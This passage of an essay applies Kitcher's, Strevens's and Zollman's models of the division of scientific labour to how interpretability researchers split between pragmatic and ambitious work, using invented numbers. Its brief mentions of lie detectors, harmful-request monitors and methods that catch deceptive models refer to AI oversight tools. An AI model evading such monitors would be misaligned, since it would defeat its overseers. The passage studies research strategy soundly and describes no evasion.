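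Google DeepMind and its critics could agree on every number here and still disagree about what newcomers should do, because they could differ on how the field was initially split between the two camps. Arb Research's 2025 headcounts are consistent with both views. If we count only work labelled pragmatic, about 17% of the people in the two camps were doing it, and in this example another 54 should join them. If we also count probes, steering and lie detection, the camps were about equal in size, and only about 20 more people should move to pragmatic work.

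Nobody in the example has a personal reason to stop at 71. Someone choosing where to work sees that the group of pragmatic researchers has a nearly one in two chance of success, while a lone ambitious researcher has a 0.7% chance. If she wants to belong to the group that succeeds, she joins the larger one, and so does everyone after her.

The 29 who stay behind also protect the field against a shared mistake. Suppose the field has the two ceilings the wrong way round, and ambitious work actually has the higher one. The chance of success is then only 0.19 if everyone does pragmatic work, but 0.44 if 30 people have stayed on ambitious work.

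### Competing for credit

Kitcher suggests that selfish researchers might divide the work better. If they want a prize, and everyone using a successful method is equally likely to win it, a crowded method becomes less attractive because more people share the same chance. With the numbers above, people would leave pragmatic work until 87 remained. The field's chance would then be 0.51, close to the best possible.

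The priority rule in science is something like this prize, since it gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the rule helps spread researchers efficiently across projects. It suits cases where a second success adds little to the first, as in the example.

The result depends on what researchers know and how they get credit. Kitcher admits that the researchers in his model know the odds unrealistically well, but defends this as an ordinary idealisation. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that small changes to two assumptions undo the conclusions of both Kitcher's model and Strevens's. *Division of Cognitive Labor* outlines an alternative in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches without knowing beforehand which parts are valuable.

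Strevens's later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines how the system can fail. If people start with a bias towards one programme, competition for credit may slow the rush into it, but more of them will still join than its merits justify.

Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, added social networks. In their simulation, when two people make the same discovery, news of it passes from colleague to colleague, and well-connected people tend to get the credit. Newcomers choose a research programme partly by how often people from their own social group have recently received credit there, and then choose an adviser within it. The simulated community started with the ideal division, 70 to 30, and quickly moved away from it.

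Fellowships probably weaken the effect of competition further. A fellow works partly for her mentor's recommendation and a job at a lab. The recommendation doesn't obviously lose value when seven other fellows choose similar topics, at least until they all apply for the same job. So she has less reason to avoid a crowded subject than Kitcher's prize-seekers do.

### Changing the assumptions

The best split in the invented example moves a long way when the assumptions change.

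| Assumption | Best number on pragmatic work | Chance with that split | Chance with all 100 on pragmatic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 71 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Half as much time | 92 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Both approaches depend on the same condition | 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| At most one approach can succeed | 64 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Ambitious work needs at least 40 people | 60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Ambitious work needs at least 60 people | 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

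Short timelines favour pragmatic work. Halving the time is like halving everyone's effort, so the 30 in both formulas becomes 60. Good pragmatic problems then take longer to run out, and putting everyone on pragmatic work does almost as well as the best split. This holds even without assuming that ambitious work takes longer to produce results.

Ryan Kidd hopes that AI systems will do much of the research, which would have the opposite effect. If they tripled the field's effort, to the equivalent of 300 people, the best split would put about 57% on pragmatic work. The chance of success would be 0.60, compared with 0.50 if everyone did pragmatic work, because the pragmatic approach would long since have reached its ceiling. Fast AI progress could both shorten the time available and add labour. In these formulas the two changes can cancel out, since half the time with twice the labour is the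 same amount of work.

**Correlated failures** also favour the pragmatic side. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI will resemble today's models, and neither approach can work unless it does. If it does, pragmatic work is certain to succeed given enough people, and ambitious work has at most a 40% chance. The overall chances of success are still capped at 50% and 20%, but ambitious work no longer protects the field if AGI turns out to be different, because both approaches would then fail.

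Leo Gao expects something closer to the reverse. He thinks methods based on real understanding are more likely to survive a change in how AI works, which is when pragmatic methods might fail. Kitcher's formulas assume an extreme version of this, in which at most one method can succeed. If N is the total number of people, k measures how quickly each method responds to effort, and p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings of the better and worse methods, the best number of people to put on the better method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. With the invented numbers, this is 64. Under this assumption, even the original split of 30 to 70 does slightly better than putting everyone on pragmatic work (0.50 against 0.48), whereas it did worse in the independent case.

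Variety is most useful when approaches fail for different reasons, and different names or methods don't guarantee that. According to *The simple economics of research portfolios*, society should usually support several projects on an important problem because nobody knows which will succeed. But if similar scientists run projects with highly correlated risks, they will often duplicate one another's successes. Two fellows who use different probes to detect the same kind of lie may add very little protection against failure.

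If ambitious work achieves nothing with fewer than 40 people, a 70 to 30 split wastes the 30 people assigned to it and leaves only a 0.45 chance of success. The field should either keep 40 people on ambitious work or close it down, and if the minimum is 60, it should close it down. A minimum team size therefore favours whichever side already has a large enough group, and it makes gradual drift away from ambitious research more dangerous than the original example suggests.

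Kitcher considers a similar case, in which a method progresses slowly until enough people work on it. A researcher switching alone can't make the neglected method worthwhile, so in a large community nobody switches. His remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A mentor with eight fellows is in a somewhat similar position, and could give a neglected approach the start that eight independent newcomers wouldn't, or change direction and leave an existing approach with too few people.

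Many small advances, which Rohin Shah expects, favour the pragmatic side if good problems don't run out. Suppose each pragmatic researcher adds 0.5 units of benefit and each ambitious one adds 0.2, however many colleagues they have. One hundred pragmatic researchers then produce 50 units, while 70 pragmatic and 30 ambitious researchers produce 41. Google DeepMind's claim that new practical problems keep appearing supports the assumption that good problems won't run out.

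If each approach does run out of good problems, but a second success is worth as much as the first, the field does best with 64 people on pragmatic work, which is slightly more variety than in the original example. The calculation is the same as Kitcher's. Strevens gives an intermediate case in *Herding and the quest for credit*, where two cures for a disease help overlapping groups of patients. Two safety methods that catch different but overlapping sets of deceptive models would be similar.

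### When everyone sees the same results

The researchers in Kitcher's model know the odds from the start, but those in the philosopher Kevin Zollman's models from 2007 and 2010 have to learn them through experiments. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain Zollman's set-up with doctors and two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the doctors know only that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse.

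1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug.
2. In every round she gives whichever drug she prefers to, say, 1,000 patients.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and revises her confidence using the standard rule of probability.
4. The rounds continue until everyone has abandoned the new drug or become almost certain that it is better.

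Doctors learn about the new drug only while somebody is prescribing it. If it does badly by chance and they all stop, no new evidence will correct the mistake. Zollman compared groups in which everyone shared results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor heard from only two others. The rings took longer to agree but chose the better drug more often, because a misleading result reached only a few people at a time.

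Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a period of disagreement long enough to test the alternatives properly but not so long that people never agree. Either stubborn researchers or poor communication can provide it. When he combined the two, some groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

His real example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a doctor examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. For more than 20 years afterwards, few people seriously pursued the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, although it turned out to be right. Later historical research suggests that doctors had given up the idea before the study appeared, so the case may not illustrate the danger of sharing results.

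Rosenstock and her colleagues reran Zollman's model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors, sharing everything did no detectable harm once the new drug worked at least 52.5% of the time. At 51%, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points. They also tried 100 doctors with Zollman's original drugs. The ring was right every time, compared with 99.12% of the time for the fully connected group, but it needed 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20.

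Limited communication helped only when learning was hard: there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues think real communities often don't meet these conditions, though they warn that nobody knows how well such simple models match real science. In a related model, groups did better fully connected if their researchers tried the option they thought was worse often enough.

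Rosenstock and colleagues found that groups needed transient diversity in all the models they discuss. They recommend letting everyone see the data while some people keep investigating the less popular option, or demanding more evidence before anyone drops it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently unrelated ways of improving group decisions, from people's reluctance to change their minds to errors in communication, work by increasing transient diversity.

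Interpretability meets some of the conditions for Zollman's effect. When researchers began to lose confidence in SAEs, they had very few practical tests to judge them by. But SAE probes clearly lost in Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, so the options there weren't nearly equal. The comparison is much less clear for finding unknown concepts, so a field that dropped SAEs for every purpose after the probing results could have been making Zollman's mistake.

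As a precaution, some researchers could persist after the first bad results, as Anthropic did with its circuit-tracing tools. This would be better than asking Nanda to tell his fellows less, which would make little sense. However, Google DeepMind's two-week checks could discourage newcomers from persisting.

### How to measure variety

Measuring whether a field is narrowing requires a definition of variety. The simplest measure is the number of topics, but it counts a topic with two researchers as much as one with 200. A better measure also accounts for how evenly researchers are spread across topics. One version squares each topic's share of researchers, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. Six topics with equal numbers of researchers score 6, but the score falls close to 1 if nearly everyone works on one of them.

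Neither measure accounts for the fact that some topics are almost the same. A lie detector and a monitor for harmful requests have more in common than either has with a complete account of GPT-1. A third measure is the average distance between the topics of two researchers chosen at random. Analysts can estimate these distances from the words or citations that papers share, as Xing and colleagues did for mentors and mentees.

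The measures can give different results for the same change. In an invented example, 75 of the 150 people in reverse engineering move to pragmatic interpretability. The headcounts are rough, taken from the midpoints of Arb Research's estimates for six areas of interpretability, which total 435 people. Reverse engineering and sparse coding count as close relatives, and the other four areas count as close relatives of one another. The distances are also invented, and are 0 within an area, 0.2 between close relatives and 1 otherwise.

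| Measure | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 6 | 6 |
| Evenness score | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Average distance between two researchers | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Google DeepMind could cite the evenness score as evidence that the field had become more varied, while a critic could argue from the distances that it had narrowed, since more people now work on closely related safety tasks. Both claims would be correct for the same 75 people, so a careful study would report all three measures and choose its topics and distances before looking at the results.

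### AI research as a whole

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) tried to measure how varied AI research was by using software to sort preprints into topics based on their text. They tracked variety over time and compared companies with universities. Variety had stagnated in the years before 2020. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research and more influential, judging by citations. Companies concentrated on deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing, and did less work on other methods, AI's ethical and social effects, and uses such as health.

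This resembles the worry about mentors at frontier labs, because the less varied group was also more influential. But the study didn't follow newcomers or their supervisors. Companies may have hired people who already preferred deep learning, and academics may have cited company papers because those papers were useful.

The figures also predate most of the rise of large language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* has newer ones, but we can't tell from rapid growth in one topic, such as mechanistic interpretability, whether the whole field became more or less varied.

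Since 2020, the methods that companies had concentrated on have produced today's most capable models, which suggests that this concentration was very good for making AI more capable. It may have been worse for the subjects that Klinger and colleagues found companies neglecting, but nobody can test how those subjects would have developed with more people working on them.
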